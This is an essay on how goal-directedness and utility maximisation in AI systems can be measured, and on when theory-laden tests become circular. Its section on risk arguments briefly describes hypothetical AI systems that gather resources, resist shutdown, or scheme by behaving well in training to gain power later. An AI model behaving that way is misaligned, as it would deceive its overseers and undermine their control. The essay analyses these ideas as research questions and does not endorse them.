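# Theory-ladenness in definitions of goal-directedness: can any of them test whether agents maximise something?

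## Background: policies, utility functions and four ways to define goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed when it acts in pursuit of a goal, as an animal does when it looks for food. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long tried to work out when we should say that something has a goal. More recently, AI safety researchers have tried to quantify goal-directedness, because many of their worries concern systems that pursue a goal competently and gather resources or resist shutdown in the process.

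Suppose a researcher argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise some quantity, and a colleague asks for a measurement. They need a procedure that takes a system's behaviour and returns a verdict or a score. People base such procedures on a theory of what goals are, and in the most readily available theory, having a goal just means maximising something. The procedure may then return "maximiser" because of its design, whatever the system did. Philosophers call a measurement theory-laden when its result depends on theoretical assumptions as well as on observation, and this looks like a bad case. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that a goal-directedness score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and that nobody can claim it as an objective property of the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues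 (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, don't go so far, but they start from the admission that the field has no established method for attributing goals reliably.

### A mouse, its policy and its preferences

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces its measure with a small example that is enough to explain the vocabulary. A mouse starts at the centre of a grid, and a piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

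A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions based on its observations. Two numbers specify the mouse's policy completely: the probability that it moves left when the cheese is on the left, and the probability that it moves left when the cheese is on the right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the policy (1, 0), and one that always moves left has (1, 1). A mouse that tosses a coin has (0.5, 0.5), and one that goes to the cheese four times in five has (0.8, 0.2).

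An observer can't see a policy directly and has to estimate it from how often the system takes each action. Arghal and colleagues, for example, had a language model navigate to a goal square on a grid. They ran it ten times on each grid and counted how often it took each action in each position. If a mouse moves towards the cheese in eight of ten trials, we know it sometimes errs, but ten trials are too few to tell reliably whether its true rate of doing so is 0.7 or 0.9.

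A utility function ranks outcomes, states or histories by assigning them numbers. In the mouse example, it assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference, so the higher number for cheese means only that the mouse prefers cheese. Bentham and Mill treated utility as a measure of pleasure. The modeller chooses whether to assign the numbers to the end result, the state of the grid, or the whole history of what the mouse saw and did.

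Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is under a given policy:

$$EU = \sum_{o} P(o)\,U(o)$$

The mouse that reaches the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has an expected utility of 1. The coin-tosser has 0, and so does the mouse that always turns left, since the cheese is on the left half the time. A policy maximises expected utility if no available policy has a higher expected utility.

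Doubling every utility, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change how policies compare. But once there are three outcomes, the relative spacing of the utilities matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With utilities of 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for staying dry with one and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, which rank the outcomes in the same order, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. So "she maximises expected utility" is a stronger claim than "she has a consistent order of preference". The mouse has only two outcomes, so spacing doesn't matter. MacDermott and colleagues point out that only three utility functions over the cheese differ in substance: one assigns more utility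 to getting it, one assigns more to missing it, and one assigns the same to both.

Expected utility theory can also be used either as a norm for how to choose or as a description of how someone does choose. Its record as a description is mixed, and according to the same encyclopedia entry it makes faulty predictions about people in many real-life decisions. Maximisation arguments assume or conclude that capable agents act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, so they need the descriptive reading.

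### Longer tasks and causes

When one choice leads to others, researchers usually describe the situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states and actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken.

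If the cheese is three squares away instead of one, the state is the mouse's square together with the side the cheese is on. Each action moves the mouse one square unless a wall stops it, and the mouse gets a reward when it reaches the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the cheese one step later is worth nine tenths as much, so a slower mouse does worse. The original example is the special case with a single decision. If the mouse can smell which way the cheese lies but does not know its own position, the process is partially observable, and the mouse's policy has to depend on what it smells. Arghal and colleagues left the whole grid visible in their experiment partly to avoid this complication, since standard algorithms then give the optimal policy.

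A causal graph draws each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow. The mouse's graph has three nodes: the cheese's position, the mouse's move and the result. An arrow runs from the cheese's position to the move, because the mouse looks before it moves, and arrows run from both of these to the result. The arrows represent what would happen if someone interfered. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese four times in five, and an observer cannot see the cheese. If she sees the mouse go left, she should think the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8. But if she picks the mouse up and puts it down on the left, the probability stays at one half, because where she puts the mouse doesn't depend on where the cheese is.

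To treat the move as a choice, the modeller relabels it as a decision and marks another node as the utility that the decision serves. The graph is then a causal influence diagram. These labels are easier to add than to justify, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often just assume them.

### Scoring a prediction

Several definitions depend on how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, which is usually measured by a log-probability score. Before each move a mouse makes, a forecaster gives a probability for each direction. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the direction the mouse took. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores.

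Suppose a forecaster always gives 80% to the move towards the cheese. She scores −0.22 when the mouse goes there and −1.61 when it does not. If the mouse goes there four times in five, her average is −0.50. Someone who always says fifty-fifty gets −0.69 whatever the mouse does. An overconfident forecaster who says 99% averages −0.93 against the same mouse, which is worse than always saying fifty-fifty, and one who says 100% falls to minus infinity at the first wrong turn. A single wrong turn therefore rules out the hypothesis that the mouse pursues cheese without error. Anyone who still wants to credit this mouse with a goal has to add an assumption about how its mistakes would be distributed.

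| The mouse's policy | Expected utility | Average score of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always to the cheese | 1 | −0.22 |
| To the cheese four times in five | 0.6 | −0.50 |
| Coin toss | 0 | −0.92 |
| Always left | 0 | −0.92 |
| Always away from the cheese | −1 | −1.61 |

The mouse that tosses a coin and the mouse that always turns left have identical entries in both columns. Yet a forecaster who had noticed the second mouse's habit would get a perfect score of 0 for predicting its behaviour, without referring to the cheese.

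### Four families of definition

Most proposals for inferring goals from behaviour belong to one or more of four families. The first comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described the intentional stance in *True Believers* (1981) as a strategy for prediction. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Any system that this strategy predicts reliably counts as having beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988, abstract). Our mouse qualifies if we can reliably predict its next move by assuming that it wants the cheese and can see it.

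Definitions in the compression family attribute a goal to a system when doing so gives a shorter description of it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes the same system both as a device, by its input-output rule, and as an agent, by the function it optimises, and compares the two descriptions. A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws than by a wish to reach the ground, which would not explain why its path is a parabola. A network that plays the board game go is easier to describe by the goal of winning than by its huge list of weights.

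Another definition, from Kenton and colleagues, is based on causal influence. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose the grid is changed so that a step to the left moves the mouse to the right. A mouse that is after cheese will change its steps once it finds this out. But a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it won't change its behaviour if the pipe is widened.

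In the competence family of definitions, a system is directed at a goal if it achieves the goal well, or as well as its abilities permit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) take the second option in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. On their account, a short-sighted mouse that finds the cheese six times in ten may be fully goal-directed, if that is the best its eyesight allows.

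A single measure can belong to several of these families at once, so the family names are only a rough guide to what a definition relies on. MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's idea that attributing goals is justified when it helps predict behaviour, and define their measure within a causal model. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless list it among the approaches that equate goal-directedness with task performance. Kenton and colleagues read the compression definition as another interpretation of the intentional stance, and say their own proposal may also be an elaboration of that stance.

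### Which comes first, the goal or the system?

All four families of definitions require some prior idea of what a goal is. The obvious definition is circular, because it says that a goal is what a goal-directed system pushes towards and that a goal-directed system is one that pursues a goal. Both statements are true, but they help only readers who can already recognise either a goal or a goal-directed system.

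A researcher can begin by stipulating either what a goal is or which systems are goal-directed. She can rule, for instance, that a goal is a utility function over certain features of the world, and then look for systems that fit one. Or she can collect examples that everybody accepts as goal-directed and look for what they share. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work of the second kind, in which researchers train a classifier on the internal states of networks they have already sorted into more and less goal-directed.

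Starting with the goals means deciding how finely to divide them. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go for cheese it could only eat later. On the one-move grid, the same step can be best for all these goals, so watching the mouse will not tell us which one it has. The choice of which goals to list matters just as much. The mouse that always turns left shows no sign of having a goal if the list covers only what happens to the cheese, but it pursues a goal flawlessly if the list also includes "be on the left".

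## State what the maximisation argument claims and what would count against it

If "be on the left" counts as a goal, then the mouse that always turns left has one, and a short proof extends this to every possible mouse. So the question "will advanced AI systems maximise something?" is too loose to test. People who argue about it mean claims of very different strength, and they often argue for a weak claim and then rely on a strong one.

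### Coherence, convergence and training

Coherence arguments start from the idea that a competent agent doesn't throw away what it values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* introduces them with an example about pizza. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with a mushroom pizza, she pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, another to swap that for onions, and a third to get back to mushrooms. She now has the pizza she started with and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better in a respect she cares about and worse in none. According to the coherence argument, advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, and agents can do that only if they act as expected-utility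 maximisers.

People who make this argument usually cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with given probabilities. An agent's preferences match the ranking by expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when they satisfy four axioms, which Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems*:

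- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

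Instrumental-convergence arguments assume that an agent maximises something and infer what else it would do. Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would all protect those goals from modification and acquire resources, because both steps help with almost any goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved that, in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions.

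A small example illustrates these theorems. A mouse stands at a junction. The left path leads to one chamber and the right path to three, and the mouse will end up in one of the four. An observer doesn't know which chamber it likes best. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, the favourite is on the right with probability 3/4, so she should bet that the mouse goes right. But she has assumed that the mouse maximises a utility function over chambers, and the calculation is no evidence that it does.

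Arguments from training rely on the fact that developers reward AI systems for results and keep the versions that get better ones. A system that keeps undoing its own progress will get worse results than one that doesn't. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists such selection as one of three ways coherence could come to matter in practice. The other two are that an agent might notice and repair its own conflicting preferences, and that coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

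It is less clear that selection favours a maximiser in particular. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* argues that pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, but pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of environments favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even though those instincts would fail in the crypto market.

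Together, these arguments seem to lead from "the agent makes no silly trades" to "the agent will gather resources and resist shutdown". But the inference works only if "maximiser" means the same thing in each argument.

### Why every policy maximises something

Take any deterministic policy π and let *h* be a complete history of observations and actions. Define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

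A system that follows π produces only histories with utility 1, whatever its environment does, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a higher utility, so no policy has a higher expected utility, which means that π maximises expected utility.

The utility has to attach to the whole history. Suppose we instead gave one point for each step on which the system followed π, and π walks into a trap on step three. Following π would earn three points. A system that deviated once to avoid the trap and then followed π for another 97 steps would earn 99, so π would no longer be optimal.

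If the mouse is indifferent between all histories, its random policy of going to the cheese four times in five is optimal, because every policy is. But no utility function over histories makes it the only optimal policy. Its expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic rules it mixes, so at least one of those rules does at least as well. Every random policy therefore maximises the expected value of some utility function, but always ties with at least one deterministic rule.

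Given this result, no behaviour could count against the bare claim. If the mouse goes to the cheese, it maximises one utility function, and if it runs in circles until it starves, it maximises another. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that whatever an agent did, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The same difficulty arises whenever a researcher fits a utility function to behaviour from a rich enough set of candidates.

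The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has testable consequences once someone fixes the outcomes and records choices between lotteries over them. The trivial construction works by treating every history as a separate outcome, so the system never faces the same choice twice.

### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the triviality result against the coherence argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his premises as the claims that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches on the floor is harmless, yet it maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Grace concludes that, since plenty of behaviour is harmless,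 no notion of maximisation that covers all behaviour can show that AI is dangerous.

I expect few people to dispute the logic, and the *Comment* calls it technically sound. Grace objects that logic is the wrong standard. Coherence could matter by making some kinds of behaviour more probable, even if it rules nothing out.

Whether behaviour can be evidence that a system maximises something depends on which utility functions we expect systems to have. In the one-move cheese example, the mouse can follow four deterministic rules: go to the cheese, avoid it, always go left, or always go right. Suppose we think the mouse maximises some utility function over histories but have no idea which, so we consider each rule equally likely to be the one it favours. Each rule then has a probability of 1/4, just as it would if the mouse had picked a rule at random. Seeing the mouse go reliably to the cheese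 therefore doesn't favour maximisation over random choice. The more specific hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese gives the cheese rule a probability of 1, so the same observation favours that hypothesis over random choice by four to one.

I find Grace's second point stronger. An observer can invent preferences that make some behaviour look coherent, but the system may have other preferences, and if those conflict, it has a reason to change. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could say the program just likes that sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently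 from one choice to the next, it could do better by its own standards.

She expects such repairs to make systems more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. A creature that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. A creature that stops trading back and forth at a loss will push harder in whatever direction it was already going.

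This reply depends on the system having preferences that are distinct from its behaviour. Grace defends the idea with an example of two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars stand still, but the quarrelling couple will probably drive off once they agree. Someone who measures only how the cars move can't detect this difference until one of them leaves. To apply the idea to a neural network, we'd need some way of finding conflicting preferences inside it.

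Grace claims only a tendency of unknown strength. She notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with no preferences.

### Do competent agents even have to maximise?

Shah grants that coherent agents maximise expected utility but denies that this tells us much. Thornley disputes the claim that Shah grants. He reviews the theorems people cite and finds that none shows that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, as the coherence argument requires. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects undominated policies with expected-utility maximisation,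 but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts most. An agent can fail to prefer either of two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If it doesn't, she has what he calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

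We could try to pump money out of her with two trades. She starts with the egg and a dollar. We offer her the album for both, and she might accept. We then offer her the egg alone for the album, and she might accept again, which would leave her a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't require her to make both trades. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option that is strictly worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has traded away the egg and the dollar, she will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He argues that an agent can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. The rule protects it from every money pump aimed at Completeness.

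The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume Completeness. If an agent can violate Completeness without being money-pumped, the other three arguments don't apply to that agent either.

Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem, which describes an agent by how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can make a net profit by leading the agent round a loop of worlds, its willingness to pay can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that ruling out cycles isn't nearly enough to establish expected-utility maximisation. Shah's agent also has a price for every swap, so the description already assumes Completeness. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier authors had made an error or just left an assumption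 unstated. Shah added that one can't argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, though he thinks there are plausible arguments of other kinds that AI systems will be goal-directed.

The woman with the album also shows how incomplete preferences might turn up in an experiment. In one run she gives up the egg and the dollar for the album. In another she starts with the album and swaps it for the egg alone. Either run by itself is consistent with maximising a utility function. But a function that fit both runs would have to rank the album at least as high as the egg with the dollar, and the egg alone at least as high as the album. It would then rank the egg alone at least as high as the egg with the dollar, although she reliably takes the dollar when we offer it.

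Adam Bales examines the argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). Riley Harris's summary for the Global Priorities Institute divides the argument into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximisers will do. Bales argues that all three are false. Thornley's rule bears on the second claim and the triviality result on the third. Against the first, a system might reasonably remain exploitable if nobody is around to exploit it, or if guarding against every possible series of trades would use more resources than the trades themselves would.

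I think the best reply is to claim only that expected utility theory is a fruitful way to model advanced AI, which is the question posed in the abstract on PhilPeople. A model can be fruitful without being exactly true. Assuming that a chess engine is trying to win helps predict its moves, even though it makes mistakes. But anyone who makes this defence gives up the claim to have derived maximisation from rationality. They need evidence that the model predicts a particular system well, and they have to specify the utility function before looking at the behaviour it is meant to predict.

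### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that a system maximises some utility function over whole histories. No behaviour contradicts it.

A stronger claim is that the system maximises a utility function over states of the world, such as which chamber the mouse ends up in. To make this claim testable, its proponent must say which features of the world belong to the state and exclude the function that gives every state the same number, since that function would make everything optimal again. If the state consists only of a person's pizza and her money, for example, then her paying to go round the circle of pizzas contradicts the claim.

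People also contradict it in a famous experiment due to the economist Maurice Allais. Offered a choice between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, many take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of one million or a 10% chance of five million, many of the same people choose the five million. Write U(0), U(1) and U(5) for the utilities of the three amounts. The first choice requires

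$$0.11\,U(1) > 0.10\,U(5) + 0.01\,U(0)$$

and the second requires the opposite inequality. No utility function over amounts of money can satisfy both. One can still rescue the claim by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as an outcome of its own, but that is a step back towards utilities over histories, and each further step of this kind leaves less for an experiment to contradict.

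Convergence arguments need at least this second claim. Suppose the mouse at the junction now cares about its sequence of movements and not about where it ends up. It makes three moves whichever way it turns, pushing against a wall if it has to, and each complete sequence has its own random utility. Equally many sequences begin with left and with right, so the bet on the right-hand path is no better than even, despite the three chambers there.

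The strongest claim is that the system has a simple, stable utility function over far-reaching outcomes, like the one people imagine when they worry about an AI filling the world with paperclips. It would count against this claim if the system ignored an easy and obvious chance to improve the outcome after its present task is over, because its goal probably doesn't reach that far. If the system reverses its ranking of the same outcomes from one week to the next without new information, its utility function isn't stable. If the only function that predicts its choices is about as long as a list of those choices, the function isn't simple. Observers need enough trials in enough situations to have a decent chance of noticing any of these failures.

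An agent that maximises a utility function need not keep the same one. Omohundro expected maximisers to protect their utility functions, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an artificial general intelligence might have reason to modify its own to bargain, make credible promises or resist blackmail. If other agents can partly observe its utility function, they will treat it differently depending on what they see. Miller and colleagues suggest that in a highly competitive environment, such systems might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing others. A system that changed its utility function in this way could be a maximiser at every moment, but the claim that it has one lasting goal would be false.

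### Rival explanations

Evidence that a system does well, or that its behaviour looks purposeful, supports maximisation only if we would expect something different under the alternative explanations. Four alternatives come up repeatedly.

| Rival | Observation that would favour it | Maximiser that would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing: the system takes any option that is good enough | It ignores a free improvement once it has passed some threshold | One whose utility is flat above the threshold |
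| Incomplete preferences | A small bonus on either option fails to settle the choice | One that is nearly indifferent and makes random errors |
| Habits and rules | It keeps up a routine after the result has lost its value | One that values the routine itself |
| Goals that change with context | It ranks the same outcomes differently in different settings | One whose utility function includes the setting |

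The rivals are still testable despite the last column, because each of these maximisers should also behave in other ways we can check. One that cares only about passing a threshold should still take easy precautions to raise its chances of passing from 99% to 99.9%, while a satisficer that has found an acceptable plan may not bother. Similarly, if a full mouse still runs to the cheese, we can say that it values running, but then it should also run when there has never been any cheese.

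Context-dependent goals are perhaps the hardest to tell from a single complicated utility function. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* discusses shard theory, which holds that values are influences on decisions that operate in particular contexts and that reinforcement strengthens or weakens. Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds might learn to plan without wasting resources that could have brought her more of either. That wouldn't give her one utility function that governs everything she does. On this view, competent planning is weak evidence for the strongest claim.

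### How much the risk arguments need

Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a cleanly goal-directed system, one can separate the goal from the machinery that pursues it, such as the system's world model and ability to plan, so changing the goal would redirect the same machinery. In a messily goal-directed system, the pursuit of goals comes out of a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say where the goals stop and the abilities begin. He says he isn't fully clear on the distinction.

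Carlsmith compares it with how "sphex-ish" a system is. The term comes from a wasp whose nesting routine philosophers often cite as an example of rigid behaviour. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal, but its heuristics stop serving that goal if circumstances change slightly. He treats this as a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but she can also reach for a cookie without having decided to.

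Carlsmith argues that the usual worries about AI are compatible with messy goals, since humans seek power without having tidy utility functions. So showing that a system violates the Independence axiom, or that its preferences have gaps, refutes a claim about expected utility but does not undermine most of the case for concern. On Carlsmith's account, that case does require the system to generalise competently to new situations in ways that its supposed goal predicts, and to reason about means to that end. This requirement is weaker than exact maximisation of a simple function but much stronger than scoring well in training, and a system could fail to meet it. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly in some ways that help it win but is brittle in others.

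Some risk arguments require more. Carlsmith's report is mainly about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a model would have to behave well because it calculated that doing so would help it gain power, and be ready to stop if that calculation changed. A model with only a collection of helpful habits couldn't easily do that. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that advanced models are goal-directed enough for such questions to arise. But he also lists confusion about goal-directedness, especially the habit of picturing AI systems as expected-utility maximisers, among his top candidates for where thinking about alignment may have gone substantially wrong.

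## Decide when a measure's own assumptions make a test circular

A measuring procedure that assumes agents maximise something can sometimes still test whether they do. Physicists often use a theory to build the instruments they test it with, and philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about when that is harmless.

### Theory in the instrument and in the observer

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that instrument readings mean nothing without theory. For example, inferring a temperature from the height of a column of mercury requires assuming that mercury expands when heated, and by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that without such assumptions, nobody could tell what a reading is evidence for.

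Duhem also held that an experiment never refutes a single hypothesis, only a group of them. Suppose we predict that a mouse will go left because it wants cheese, and it goes right. Perhaps it doesn't want cheese, but perhaps it wasn't hungry or couldn't smell the cheese that day. We can always keep the hypothesis that it wants cheese by giving up one of the others.

In 1958, the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson extended the argument from instruments to eyesight. Franklin (2015), in *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment*, illustrates Hanson's point with a photograph from a cloud chamber, a device that makes the tracks of charged particles visible. A trained physicist sees an unstable particle breaking up into a proton and a pi meson, while anyone else sees an upside-down V. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew on an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people trick playing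 cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing a normal card, and said that something looked wrong only after repeated exposures. Kuhn inferred that scientists with different theories may see different things when they watch the same experiment.

But people with different theories sometimes see the same thing. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what happens when something burns. Priestley taught Lavoisier to test a gas by adding nitric oxide to a tube of it over water and watching the water level. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance he believed burning bodies give off, and Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen. After changing his mind, Lavoisier went on reporting the same water levels as Priestley, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009). Brewer and Lambert reviewed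 the psychological and historical evidence and concluded that theory strongly affects perception only when what people perceive is ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge.

Most behavioural measures of goal-directedness start from counts of actions, which observers can easily agree on. Theory affects the result later, when someone turns the counts into a score.

### Using a theory and guaranteeing it

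A measure may use some theory, use the theory under test, or be unable to return a result unfavourable to that theory. Only the last of these makes a test worthless, though people often confuse the three.

Every measure uses some theory. A vet who takes a dog's temperature relies on the physics of her thermometer, and this is no problem because she isn't testing that physics.

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops, and he planned the experiment on the very assumption he was testing, that charge comes in equal units. James Woodward, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Millikan might still have found no single stable value for the charge.

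Physicists planning an experiment at Fermilab at first assumed that weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between neutrinos and matter, didn't exist. The equipment would record an event only if it detected a particle called a muon, which neutral-current events don't produce. As Franklin recounts, the experiment in this form could not have detected neutral currents even if they existed. After theorists told the team that a new theory predicted them, the team changed the design, and the experiment became one of the first to discover them.

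Researchers can also remove a test's ability to fail after they have run it. Millikan wrote "Publish" next to his data for one oil drop. He then calculated a charge that didn't match the others, wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out. *Theory-laden experimentation* (2013) introduces the term "theory-driven data reliability judgments" for cases where a theory influences which data people trust. Someone measuring a mouse's goals does the same if she counts each step towards the cheese as evidence of a goal and dismisses each step away as noise.

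Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, treat theory-ladenness as a problem when the assumptions rule out a contrary result or make it very unlikely even if they are false, or when there is no independent check on the process that relies on them. Gravitational-wave astronomy comes close to having both problems. Physicists use models based on general relativity to infer from a signal which objects collided, and then want to use the answer to test general relativity's description of the collision. They have no separate way to observe the objects. But they can subtract the predicted wave from the data and see whether the remainder looks like noise, or check whether the low- and high-frequency parts of the signal imply the same objects. If relativity were wrong about such collisions, either check might reveal it.

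### What thermometers took for granted

Suppose we want to know whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. We make a thermometer by marking where the mercury stands in melting ice and in boiling water, and dividing the distance between the marks into 100 equal degrees. When we then heat the mercury, we're bound to find that it expands by the same amount with every degree, because we defined a degree as that amount of expansion.

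Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We want a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only Y, such as the height of the mercury. We need a law X = f(Y) to get from one to the other, and to test that law we would already have to know X. The lecture notes on his book in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce these readings from thermometers filled with three liquids:

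| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every liquid expands perfectly evenly on a temperature scale defined by its own expansion. These scales can't all be correct, but no liquid can fail a test of even expansion that uses its own scale. Similarly, the mouse that always turns left can't fail to maximise a utility function that rewards turning left.

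In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. On his scale from 0 to 80, equal parts of boiling and ice-cold water should come to 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had replaced one untested assumption with another, because his calculation depended on water needing the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

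In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 354.0°C and 360.5°C. Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled two with air at different densities, and up to about 340°C they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

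This test needed hardly any theory of heat, but it did assume that a body has only one temperature at a time, since otherwise two conflicting readings could both be correct. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value. Although Regnault had just discredited mercury thermometers, he also used them inside his air thermometers to correct for air in the connecting tubes. That was acceptable because the tubes held so little air that the errors hardly mattered.

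Comparability reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Air thermometers could all agree and still be wrong in the same way, and Regnault never showed that air expands evenly. If two types had each passed the test but disagreed, he would have had no way to choose between them. Chang thinks people made progress by repeated correction. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, built crude instruments that mostly agreed with it, used these to make the idea of temperature more precise, and then built better instruments.

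### Testing a theory with its own help

Franklin, Anderson and colleagues (1989) discuss a related puzzle in *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory*. Someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when they get hotter, but the thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated. They propose calibrating it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't rely on thermal expansion because the gas rises in pressure instead of expanding. If the two agree, we have reason to trust the mercury thermometer without presupposing the hypothesis.

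Even without calibration, using a mercury thermometer to test whether every substance expands with temperature isn't completely circular. A test on mercury itself couldn't contradict the hypothesis, but a test on water could. Just above freezing, water shrinks while the mercury in the thermometer rises. If both expanded with temperature, they would move in the same direction. So the hypothesis is false of one of them, whether or not we trust the thermometer.

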